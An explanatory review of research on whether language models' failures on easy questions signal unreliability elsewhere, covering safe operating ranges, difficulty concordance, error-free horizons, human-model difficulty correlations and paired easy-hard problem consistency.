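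The calculator analogy works best for failures that are consistent and well known. If every model miscounted letters, users could treat this like a calculator's inability to read, and still trust the model on other tasks where it has a good record. In practice, a model may count the letters correctly in one word and miscount them in the next, so even this limit is hard to learn. The analogy doesn't support trusting a model that adds 50-digit numbers correctly but gets 3913 + 92 wrong, because people would stop using a calculator that did the same.

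## The view that easy failures leave no range of questions safe to trust

The user who saw a model get 3913 + 92 wrong may never find out whether the mistake is evidence about the accuracy of the contract summary. But they now know that the model can fail a simple sum, so they no longer have a reason to skip checking simple sums. According to the third view, the main harm of an easy failure is that it removes the safe operating range in which a user could skip checking.

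How rare errors must be in such a range depends on what they cost. Suppose a wrong total in the contract's payment schedule would cost the user $5,000, and checking the total takes $5 worth of their time. Checking is worthwhile if the model gets more than one in 1,000 such totals wrong.

It takes a long record to show that errors are that rare. If a model answers *n* questions without a mistake, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is the value of *p* that solves

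$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The user would need about 3,000 correct sums in a row to support the claim that the model gets no more than one in 1,000 wrong, but an early failure can undermine that claim much faster. At that error rate, the chance of any failure in the first 20 sums is only 2%, so a user who sees one that early should doubt that simple sums are safe, whatever caused the failure.

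This view is compatible with both of the others. Even if the wrong sum doesn't help predict failures on hard tasks, it can change what the user should do, because people are less likely to check a sum than a contract summary.

### Testing 32 models from easy to hard

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Ten were GPT models from OpenAI, ten were LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve were BLOOM models from the open research project BigScience. Some were raw models, trained only to continue text, while others were trained further to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of their answers. Nine of the LLaMA and BLOOM models came in both versions, which helped separate the effect of this further training from that of size.

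The models answered questions from five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Items | Measure of human difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| City locations | Name the largest city within a given distance of another city | 2,341 | How little known the city is |
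| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | 1,544 | People's judgments of difficulty |
| Text transformations | Edit or reformat a text, such as a conference agenda | 730 | Length of the texts and how much has to change |

The researchers gave the models each item in 15 wordings, taken from or based on sources such as textbooks, exams and the internet. A program sorted the roughly 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, excuses and text that didn't address the question.

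They also ran two studies with paid online participants. In the first, people estimated how hard the items were and tried to solve some themselves. In the second, they judged whether models' answers were correct.

### What the concordance score measures

Zhou and colleagues summarised difficulty concordance by converting a model's generality, *x* = 1/*S*, into a score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{concordance} = \frac{x}{x+1} \times 100 = \frac{100}{1+S}$$

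The table applies the formula to five invented models, with difficulty running from 0 to 1.

| Invented model | Average accuracy | Concordance score | Error-free range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 0.6 and nothing above | 60% | 100 | 0 to 0.6 |
| Solves 99% of items up to 0.6 and nothing above | 59% | 94 | None |
| Solves everything up to 0.3, then declines steadily to zero at 0.9 | 60% | 85 | 0 to 0.3 |
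| Solves 10% of items at every difficulty | 10% | 77 | None |
| Solves 60% of items at every difficulty | 60% | 67 | None |

A high score therefore doesn't mean a model has a safe operating range. The model that fails 1% of easy items has the sharper drop in success rate, so it scores higher than the model that fails none up to a difficulty of 0.3.

The score also favours very weak models. A model that solves 10% of items at every difficulty scores higher than one that solves 60%, and a model that fails everything would score 100. This complicates one of the paper's main results, that instruction-trained models were correct more often than raw models but less concordant with human difficulty. The raw models may have been more concordant partly because they solved so few items. Zhou and colleagues advise reading their summary scores alongside the detailed results. Accuracy on the easiest items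 is better evidence than the score about whether a safe range exists.

### Easy errors that remained as models improved

Human difficulty predicted correctness well for every family and benchmark except BLOOM on addition, so a user who expected more mistakes on harder questions would usually have been right.

The models were still unreliable on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest items right, after a deduction for lucky guesses on the science questions. The GPT models' easy errors were most noticeable in anagrams, city locations and text transformations. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones.

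Progress of this kind can make users worse off if they check less because of it. Suppose an old model solves 90% of easy items and 20% of hard ones, and its successor solves 90% and 60%. People will reasonably give the better model more work. But its answers to easy items need as much checking as before, and users impressed by its answers to hard items may check the easy ones less.

The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect from the easiest questions up to medium difficulty. In Universitat Politècnica de València's press release about the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, the researcher Yael Moros Daval says there is no "safe zone" in which models can be trusted to work perfectly. That is true if the standard is perfection, but a user who could tolerate an occasional error might still have found GPT-4 good enough for basic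 science. However, the easier science questions came from OpenBookQA, a public collection from 2018, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training and might have done worse on new ones.

### Wrong answers in place of refusals

A model could also be safe to use if it declined every question it would otherwise get wrong. It would then leave some easy questions unanswered, but the user could rely on the answers it gave.

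In the study, avoidant answers became much less common between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, and had almost disappeared by GPT-4. Wrong answers replaced many of them. Much of the raw models' avoidance consisted of text that nobody could read as an answer, so it wasn't a sign of caution. Even so, a user is more likely to copy a plausible wrong total into a payment schedule than a meaningless reply.

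Zhou and colleagues also calculated how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of avoiding the question, among the questions it did not get right. This share rose with training computation in the models for which that amount was known. Models also did not become reliably more cautious on harder questions. Avoidance rose with difficulty in a few cases, but rarely faster than the number of wrong answers.

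### Whether people can spot the errors

Easy errors would matter less if users noticed them. If a model gets 5% of easy questions wrong and the user misses one in ten of those errors, one answer in 200 is both wrong and accepted. For that rate to fall to one in 1,000, the user could miss no more than one error in 50.

In the second human study, participants marked each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to a fairly wide range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. For example, a reader can see whether a proposed word uses the right letters even if they couldn't have found the word themselves. Zhou and colleagues found very few other areas where people accepted wrong answers rarely enough for the area to count as safe.

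Participants could tell when a question was hard but still often accepted wrong answers to it, even though they could have said they were unsure.

These results come from people judging answers for a survey. Someone about to sign a contract might be more careful and could redo the sum on a calculator, but a safe operating range would have made that check unnecessary.

### Limits of the study

Some of the items counted as easiest may not have been easy. Zhou and colleagues give three city questions as examples, one of which is to name the largest city less than 27 km from Toronto. Participants expected more than 91% of average people to fail each of the three. Because the researchers split each benchmark's items into 30 groups of equal size, even the easiest group of city questions could contain many that most people would get wrong. A model's mistakes on those questions would be little evidence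 of whether it can be trusted with easy ones.

The results also average over 15 wordings. The raw GPT models and all the LLaMA models were very sensitive to wording, and some could answer easy questions only when the researchers chose the prompt carefully. For those models, a skilled user might have had a safer range than the average suggests. The later GPT models were more stable, but the effect of wording still varied with difficulty. Some wordings that worked well on hard questions produced more errors on easy ones, so choosing a prompt by testing it on hard questions could have made the answers to easy ones worse. The researchers had no data on how often real users choose each wording.

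Mistakes in the tests themselves also make it hard to show that a range is safe. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail one question in 100. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) used only 26 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, because the others had grading errors.

People have no safe operating range either by a strict enough standard, since participants expected some people to fail to unscramble even "efe". But a person's success on a hard sum is good evidence that they can also do an easy one, which may be the more relevant difference between people and language models.

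The largest limitation today is the age of the models. Zhou and colleagues tested no reasoning models and none that could use tools such as calculators, and they acknowledge that such systems might behave differently. Their figures show how models changed up to 2023, so the claim that no range of questions is safe to trust now needs newer evidence.

### Evidence from newer models

In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that the mismatch between what is difficult for people and for models might shrink over time. Alongside their 2024 paper, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published examples from newer models, including OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview. Given scrambled words, o1-preview turned a 19-letter string into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy".

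These examples refute the claim that o1-preview never failed short anagrams, since a single failure is enough to do so. But the researchers chose them to illustrate the problem, so the examples can't show whether the model's error rate was one in ten or one in 10,000. A user needs to know that rate to decide whether to check the model's answers.

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tests this more systematically, though only in mathematics. It uses 339 problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, with error rates based on hundreds of thousands of students. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with a high reasoning setting, scored 99.4%, or about two mistakes. This is far from the results for GPT-4 and LLaMA, and suggests that a strong reasoning model can be right almost all the time over a wide range of school mathematics.

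The test is too small to show that a model meets the user's standard of one error in 1,000. It has 148 problems that at most half of the students missed, and a model that solved all of them could still have a true error rate of 2%, by the same calculation as before. Other models scored lower, with GPT-5.1 at 93.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 87.6%, both at their highest reasoning settings in the test.

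Reasoning can also introduce errors on easier problems, so a user can't assume that it will only remove them. Park and colleagues looked at the 204 problems that fewer than 60% of students missed. In three model families, the model usually solved 2% to 5% of these problems without extended reasoning but usually failed them with it. For example, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered "4" to a problem that 38% of students missed, but with more reasoning it got the problem wrong in all five attempts. Overall, reasoning still helped much more than it hurt.

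How hard people find a question may also become a less useful guide to which answers to check. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, what was hard for people became a poorer predictor of what was hard for the model. Reasoning models still tend to fail on items that people fail, though. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people correctly answered 82.5% of the items that DeepSeek-R1 solved and 47.8% of those it missed.

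### Error-free ranges

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, searched for safe ranges directly. His "zero-error horizon" is the largest size at which a model still solves every problem of that size or smaller, given one fixed prompt. In multiplication, the size of a problem is the larger of the two numbers. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, correctly answered all 15,876 multiplications up to 126 × 126, but gave 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82.

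On other tasks the range was much shorter. GPT-5.2 could tell whether the number of ones was odd or even in all 30 strings of zeros and ones of up to four digits, but it got 11000 wrong. It could tell whether brackets were balanced in strings of up to ten characters, but it called an 11-character string balanced, which is impossible with an odd number of brackets. Sato ran these tests without tools and, for multiplication, told the model to give only the number. But the reasoning version on OpenAI's website often made the bracket error too.

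The multiplication result is evidence against the strongest form of the third view, which says that no safe range exists. With Sato's prompt, a user could have trusted every product of two two-digit numbers. Most people would also not consider the first error an easy failure, because few can work out 127 × 82 in their heads. The errors with brackets and 11000 support the view better, because people can answer both questions by counting.

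A safe range may apply only to the prompt used to measure it. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-3B made no multiplication errors up to size 15 with one prompt but failed at size 13 with another. For the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the limit varied from 26 to 43 across five prompts. Sato suggests using the lowest result from several prompts when mistakes would be dangerous. This makes the range more trustworthy but still doesn't cover untested prompts, such as a sum in the middle of a contract.

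His measure is also very strict, because a single error ends the range. A model that fails once in the first 10,000 problems can have the same zero-error horizon as a model that fails hundreds of times just past the same point. The user with the payment schedule could accept the first model but should reject the second. Average accuracy can also hide differences between models. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B both answered 98.6% of multiplications up to 99 × 99 correctly, but their error-free ranges ended at 33 and 42, respectively.

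The evidence on longer tasks is more limited. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions, at the three difficulty levels of a benchmark called GAIA. Task difficulty had no systematic relation to how well the agents handled disturbances. If that holds more widely, giving an agent easier tasks won't alone protect a user against such disturbances.

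### How an average can hide unreliable areas

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) offers a theory of how a model can be good on average and still be hard to trust. He compares the model's knowledge to a bridge with unevenly spaced supports. The model is reliable near a support and less reliable in the middle of a long gap.

Suppose the gaps alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long ones. The average gap they experience is

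$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}$$

This is called the inspection paradox. If someone needed the experienced average to be below 6 metres and were told only that the average gap is 5 metres, they would wrongly think the bridge was acceptable.

In the full model, questions lie along a line and the AI system has the correct answers at randomly scattered points. For a question *x* between two known points *a* and *b*, it estimates the answer from those points, with an expected squared error of

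$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

The error is zero at the known points and greatest halfway between them. Averaged over a gap, it is one-sixth of the gap's length. With λ known points per unit of the line, the average gap is 1/λ long, but a randomly chosen question falls in a gap with an average length of 2/λ. Users therefore meet an average error of 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) for a gap of average length.

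If testers chose questions the same way users do, their questions would fall in the long gaps just as often, and an ordinary benchmark would give the right average error rate. So the doubling doesn't mean that such benchmarks report half the true rate. Gans notes that the result depends on how testers choose their questions. A benchmark understates the error rate if it favours areas where the language model does well. Users may also favour those areas, since common questions are probably well covered in training. They would then meet fewer errors than Gans's model predicts.

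Gans also argues that larger models remain uneven. If engineers double the number of supports, the gaps in the example shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and the longer ones still make up 80% of the distance. But someone who can cross gaps of up to 6 metres can now use the whole bridge. Scaling can therefore create a safe operating range even if performance stays just as uneven in relative terms.

Gans's theory doesn't fully explain what Zhou and colleagues found. In his model, adding known points never increases the expected error on any question and lowers it on average, so answers to easy questions should improve along with answers to hard ones. But GPT-4 showed no clear improvement over GPT-3.5-turbo on easy items. The theory is more useful for showing that a model may have many safe areas that the user can't recognise, because it doesn't imply that a question people find easy will be close to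 something the model knows.

### Looking for a better signal than difficulty

If users could see how reliable a model was on each question, they would not need a safe range of difficulty. Gans's formulas imply that, for a user who on average does no better by relying on every answer than by not using the model, seeing the expected error on each question would lead them to rely on it for about 60% of questions. Their average gain over all questions would be about a third of the value of a perfect answer. This gain is an upper limit, because real signals of reliability are imperfect.

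One possible signal is how long a reasoning model works on a question. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) tested a system that sent questions to a human expert when the model's reasoning was long. With DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose from 94% to 97% when the expert received up to 20% of questions, and most of the gain came from the first 7.5%. The same method produced no gain with OpenAI's o3, so a user would have to test the signal on each model before relying on it. Even with DeepSeek-R1, about 3% of answers were wrong, 30 times the error rate at which the user could stop checking the payment schedule.

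## Whether questions that are hard for people are hard for models

The argument that a model's failure on an easy question is a warning about harder ones depends on people and models finding roughly the same questions hard. If questions that people find easy can be anywhere from easy to hard for models, failing one may be no more informative than failing a question meant for experts.

Most studies measure the overlap with a rank correlation between human and model difficulty. It is 1 if people and models put the questions in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. These numbers are easier to judge as a bet. Pick two questions at random and bet that the one people find harder is also harder for models. If the two kinds of difficulty together follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a rank correlation of ρ means that the bet wins with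 probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\left(2\sin\frac{\pi\rho}{6}\right)$$

The bet wins 60% of the time at a correlation of 0.3 and 67% at 0.5, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

### Thousands of models and rough measures of human difficulty

Kordi and colleagues used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. They fitted the simplest item response formula to each set of questions separately, then compared the resulting model difficulties with proxies for human difficulty. The table shows some of the strongest correlations in each direction.

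| Questions | Proxy for human difficulty | Rank correlation | Bets won |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Length of the answer | 0.56 | 70% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 | 67% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | Length of the question | 0.42 | 64% |
| MATH | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 | 47% |
| MuSR (puzzles set in long stories) | Length of the answer | −0.13 | 46% |
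| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | Length of the answer | −0.28 | 41% |

Most of the other correlations were weak. On ARC, a set of school science questions, school grade and expert difficulty ratings had only a slight positive correlation with model difficulty. The highest figure, 0.56 for answer length, is uncertain because a caption in the same paper describes the answer-length correlations as consistently negative.

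Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a question hard for models differs from what makes it hard for people. Their numbers support only the narrower conclusion that these proxies are poor guides to model difficulty. We have little reason to think that people find a multiple-choice question harder when the right option is longer, so the −0.28 for MMLU-Pro doesn't show that people and models disagree.

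Some of the paper's examples of disagreement have the same problem. The dataset labels a question about how many people a pollster must survey as high-school level, but it falls in the hardest tenth for models. The calculation gives 1,536.6, and the options include both 1,536 and 1,537. Many adults would surely miss it. A postgraduate question about a coating method called High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering falls in the easiest tenth for models. One option includes the phrase "short, intense plasma pulses", so a person who had never heard of the method could guess the answer from the name.

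A third example is more convincing. The question is what happens to a ball rolling along the ground when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong, and it is among the hardest tenth of ARC questions for models. The dataset labels it third grade, and here the label seems about right.

Wrong answer keys don't explain the mismatch, since the researchers found only five mislabelled questions in the hardest tenth of GSM8K, less than 4% of the group. The models' order of difficulty also held for two Qwen3 models that weren't used to estimate it. Both did steadily worse from the easiest tenth of questions to the hardest, so models seem to share an order of difficulty, at least on average.

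That order also affected what models learned. Kordi and colleagues trained seven small models on one tenth of a dataset at a time and tested them on the rest. Training helped most on questions of similar model difficulty, and the benefit shrank as the gap grew. On BBH, training on the hardest questions made a model worse at easy ones. That would be surprising if solving hard questions required all the skills that easy ones do.

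### Exams that students have taken

Proxies for human difficulty are unnecessary when enough people have answered the questions. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used four sets of exam questions with difficulty ratings from tests of real students. More than 300 students had answered each medical question. They estimated how hard the questions were for models from the answers of 21 models, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5.

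| Exam | Questions | Rank correlation | Questions that over 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% |

Even with the highest of these correlations, a bettor would win only 63% of bets. One possible reason, based on the last column, is that nearly all the models solved many of the questions, which makes it hard to tell which questions are harder. With 21 models, at most two failed any question that over 90% solved. Three-quarters of the medical exam's questions are in this group, so their ranking depends on whether zero, one or two models got them wrong. Chance or the gaps of one weak model could easily decide that.

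Models were also more likely to solve the questions students found hard than to fail the ones students found easy. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were each solved by over 90% of models, compared with between 22% and 32% on the other exams. Questions that most models failed made up 1.3% of the easiest third in SAT mathematics and less than 0.5% on the other three exams.

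When a model fails a question that most students get right, the second finding matters more to the user than the correlation. On exams like these, almost every such question is one that most models also get right, so the failure is at least somewhat unusual for a model. The ability argument works best when a failure is unusual. But the figure counts only questions that more than half of the models failed, so it would leave out a question that nine of the 21 models missed. Missing that question would be a much weaker sign of low ability. The finding also may not extend to questions about counting letters or taking a car to the car wash, which are rare on exams.

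The Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* show the same mismatch on hard questions. Three people attempted each of the 200 puzzles, and on 43 puzzles all three failed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%, equivalent to missing about 22 puzzles. Even if all of its errors were among those 43, it must have solved nearly half of them.

The models in Li and colleagues' study were also poor at predicting which questions they would get wrong. The researchers gave each model the questions with their correct answers and asked it to rate how hard each question was. On average, the models rated a question they had failed as harder than one they had solved only 56% of the time. GPT-5 did best, at 67%.

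### Code that is hard to read

Some kinds of model may also follow human difficulty more closely than others. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, used an earlier experiment in which 50 computer science students read short functions and predicted their output. Each of the 20 functions had five versions: the original, one with meaningless names, one with misleading names, one with its steps rearranged to make them hard to follow, and one with both meaningless names and rearranged steps. The students' accuracy was 40% on the originals and 31% on that last version.

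Seven small models did the same task under 21 kinds of instruction.

| Model | Type | Accuracy across the five versions | Rank correlation with students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini | Reasoning | 3–6% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 52–64% | 0.37 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Reasoning | 33–45% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reasoning | 5–6% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Trained for code | 9–13% | 0.10 |
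| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-following | 12–23% | 0.08 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Trained for code | 10–13% | 0.02 |

All four reasoning models tended to fail where the students failed, but the other three models did not. Low scores alone can't explain the difference, since two of the reasoning models scored even lower than the other three. The result is still fragile, because Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation but almost never got the right answer. It solved none of the original functions with the simplest instruction, but 65% of them when told to work line by line and shown an example. Its correlation rests on a small number of successes, many of which may have depended on how the researchers prompted it.

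A model's failures can also closely resemble people's without the model being useful. Phi-4 Mini's failures were the easiest to predict from the students' results, but DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B would be much more useful to a programmer.

The students also differed in what they found hard. With misleading names, accuracy fell from 34% to 26% among beginners but rose from 40% to 56% among the most experienced students. These groups were small, so the increase may be partly chance. If it is real, how hard a question is for people depends on which people take the test, and a model can't match both groups. No model improved with misleading names as the experienced students did.

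### Marking answers and judging conversations

Two other studies define difficulty through human judgments instead of exam results. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models marked children's short written answers. A question counted as easy to mark if human markers tended to give the same scores. How easy a question was to mark had no detectable relation to how well models agreed with the human markers (estimated effect 0.00, 95% interval −0.27 to 0.28). Models did worst on some of the questions that people marked most consistently.

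All 890 results concern the same ten questions, which are too few to establish that the two orders of difficulty are unrelated. The wide interval is consistent with a modest relation in either direction. Agreement between markers is also different from a low failure rate. Markers may disagree because the marking guide is vague, in which case there may be no right answer for a model to miss.

In *FriendBench*, Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge from 20-second clips whether two people already knew each other or had just met, a question with a definite answer. Different groups received the 96 clips as transcripts, sound recordings or videos. For each clip, the researchers compared how often people judged correctly with how often all the models together did.

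| Form of the clip | Correlation over all clips | Correlation within friends and within strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Sound | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Video | 0.34 | 0.44 |

The last column is higher because the strongest models tended to answer "strangers" regardless of the clip. The best model on sound recordings identified 94% of strangers but only 40% of friends, while people did about equally well on both. A model with this bias gets most friends wrong, including pairs that people find easy to recognise, which hides the agreement between models and people on which clips are hard. Comparing friends only with friends, and strangers only with strangers, removes this effect.

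The transcripts show that people and models can find the same questions hard even when neither has any ability to answer them. People were right 50% of the time when they could only read the conversation, and the best model's 56% was not clearly better than guessing. Yet people and models made mistakes on largely the same transcripts, presumably because some strangers write or talk like friends, which misleads both.

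All these correlations come from pools of models. When Girard and colleagues replaced the pool with the single strongest model, only the correlation for video remained robust. For a user who relies on one model, human difficulty is therefore likely to predict mistakes less well than the table suggests.

### Solving time and the seven-second task

In METR's tests, models succeed less often on software tasks that take people longer. Even if this trend holds for tasks that take people anywhere from minutes to many hours, it may be too weak to identify tasks that a model will almost never fail.

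Claude Opus 4.5 shows how weak. On METR's original suite of tasks it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the slope of the curve through both points is

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} \approx 0.58$$

A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1. The curve reaches those odds at a task length of

$$t_{99} = \frac{289}{99^{1/\beta}} \approx 0.11 \text{ minutes}$$

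which is about seven seconds. The table gives other points on the same curve.

| Time a person needs | Success rate on the curve |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 10 minutes | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 100 minutes | 65% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 17 hours | 32% |

A person might be able to add 3913 and 92 in seven seconds. Taken literally, the curve implies that a model able to do half of all five-hour programming tasks would fail one in a hundred tasks that take a person seven seconds. The user with the payment schedule could accept one error in 1,000, but the curve implies an error rate that low only for tasks that take a person about an eighth of a second or less, which is not enough time to read the question.

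These figures are extrapolated from two points in the middle of the curve, using a formula in which success approaches 100% only gradually as tasks get shorter. The real success rate on seven-second tasks could be far above 99%, or lower if something unrelated to length causes the failures. The curve summarizes the tasks METR used, and one can't read a safe operating range from the part with little or no data.

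In METR's 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 failed some tasks shorter than 15 minutes, so short-task failures are not just a product of the formula. There is also direct evidence that the curve has the wrong shape in places. For Opus 4.5, the predicted success rate falls from 95% at two minutes to 79% at 30 minutes, but Nguyen and Fithian found that estimated model difficulty hardly rises over that range. If so, the time a task takes people is useful for comparing a ten-minute task with a ten-hour one, but nearly useless for comparing two tasks that each take less than half an hour.

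Solving time and failure rate can also give different measures of how hard a question is for people. In the code experiment that Le and colleagues used, students took longer once the names were meaningless, but their times did not increase further on the harder versions after that, even though their accuracy kept falling. Perhaps they gave up or guessed.

### Why the correlations conflict

The range of difficulty explains part of the conflict. Suppose human and model difficulty have a correlation of *r* over a wide range of questions, and a study uses a narrower set whose human difficulty has only a fraction *u* of the original spread. If the relation is a straight line with equal scatter throughout, the study will find

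$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.7 falls to 0.28 when the spread of question difficulty shrinks to 30% of its original size. The MATH questions that Kordi and colleagues used all came from that dataset's hardest level, which may be why the number of reasoning steps predicted difficulty on GSM8K but not on MATH. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found strong correlations over a much wider range of difficulty, using additions with one to 100 digits. They also averaged over groups of questions before comparing them, which removes much of the noise from single questions.

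Using a proxy for human difficulty weakens the measured correlation further. If answer length correlates at 0.4 with the true human failure rate, and the failure rate correlates at 0.7 with model difficulty, answer length will correlate at only 0.28 with model difficulty, provided the two are related only through the failure rate. A study that used answer length would report weak agreement between people and models even though the real agreement was strong.

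Pooling models works in the other direction. If the results of a single model have a correlation of *r*₁ with human difficulty, and the results of any two models have a correlation of *c* with each other, then the average of *n* models has a correlation of

$$r_n = \frac{r_1\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1 + (n-1)c}}$$

with human difficulty. With *r*₁ and *c* both at 0.2, a pool of 20 models reaches 0.41. No individual model has become more predictable. Each one has its own gaps and lucky guesses, and the average cancels most of them. This fits what happened in *FriendBench*, and it means that a correlation from a pool describes questions better than it describes the model someone is using.

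Scores close to 100% or zero vary too little to show much correlation, as on the medical exam. This may also explain why two findings about reasoning seem to conflict. Le and colleagues found that small reasoning models resembled people more than other models did, while *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reported that human difficulty became a poorer guide as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning may first remove the mistakes that models share with people, leaving a few that have other causes. But the two studies used different tasks and models, so this is only a possible explanation.

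These corrections don't account for all of the mismatch. For example, proxies and near-perfect scores can't explain why ChatGPT's accuracy on Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics test was almost the same at every level of difficulty. The third-grade question about the rolling ball also remains hard for models.

When researchers test both people and a pool of models, and the models don't all score near the top, correlations of about 0.3 to 0.6 between difficulty for people and difficulty for models seem typical. At 0.4, under the same bell-curve assumption as before, about a fifth of the questions in the easiest tenth for people are in the harder half for models. Failing one of these questions is much weaker evidence of low ability than failing one of the others in that tenth, and a user has no simple way to tell which are which. But if most models solve nearly every question, even the harder half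 contains few that a capable model should miss.

### Difficulty and what a question demands

A single scale of human difficulty combines everything that makes people fail, such as missing knowledge, long calculations and confusing wording. Models may handle some of these much better than people do and others no better. Two questions that equally many people fail could therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model, and knowing what each question requires would be more useful than knowing how hard people find it.

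Hardy's results offer some support for this. A question's subject predicted how well models marked it, although the consistency of human markers didn't. Models agreed less with human markers on reading questions, where the marker has to work out what a child understood from a text, than on science questions, where the right facts are easier to spot. The 95% interval for this difference, −0.37 to −0.03, narrowly excludes zero, and it too comes from ten questions.

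A label for the kind of thinking a question requires is not enough by itself. Experts labeled ARC questions by whether they require recall, understanding, application or analysis, and Kordi and colleagues found that these labels were as weakly related to difficulty for models as school grade was. Teachers designed such categories to describe how children learn. They don't separate adding up a column of figures from keeping track of the parties to a contract, which is the distinction the user with the wrong sum needs.

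## How often easy failures and hard failures go together

Researchers can avoid arguments about which of two questions is harder by comparing two versions of one problem, where the harder version requires everything the easier one does and more. If difficulty worked for models as it does for people, a model that failed the easier version would almost always fail the harder one too.

### Two versions of one problem

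Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, built 732 pairs of problems, each with an easy and a harder version. The easy versions came from public collections of school mathematics problems, short programming tasks and writing instructions with one checkable rule, such as using no commas. GPT-4 drafted several harder versions of each, and human annotators chose the best draft and corrected it if needed. The steps or knowledge needed for the easy version had to be a proper subset of those needed for the harder one. For example, the easy question might ask how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The harder version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are.

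The consistency score is the probability that a model solves the easier version, given that it solves the harder one. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the model's chances of solving the easy and hard versions of pair *i*, the score is

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score of the 19 models tested, at 92.2%. Most of that score reflects the model's accuracy on easy questions rather than a link between easy and hard ones. If solving the hard version of a question had no connection with solving the easy one, the score would equal the model's accuracy on easy questions, which averaged 88.6%.

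A user who has just seen an easy failure needs the reverse probability, which is how often the model solves the hard version after failing the easy one. If *e* is the share of easy versions solved, *h* the share of hard versions solved and *c* the consistency score, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{hard solved} \mid \text{easy failed}) = \frac{h(1-c)}{1-e}$$

The last two columns of the table apply this rule to the published scores. They are calculations, and Yang and colleagues don't report them.

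| Model and subject | Easy solved | Hard solved | Consistency score | Hard solved after easy success | Hard solved after easy failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, code | 85.5% | 80.8% | 88.1% | 83% | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, instructions | 84.2% | 74.4% | 91.8% | 81% | 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, mathematics | 96.2% | 92.8% | 96.8% | 93% | 78% |
| Claude 3 Opus, code | 81.1% | 79.0% | 85.5% | 83% | 61% |
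| Claude 3 Opus, instructions | 87.7% | 78.0% | 93.4% | 83% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Opus, mathematics | 96.5% | 93.7% | 96.6% | 94% | 91% |

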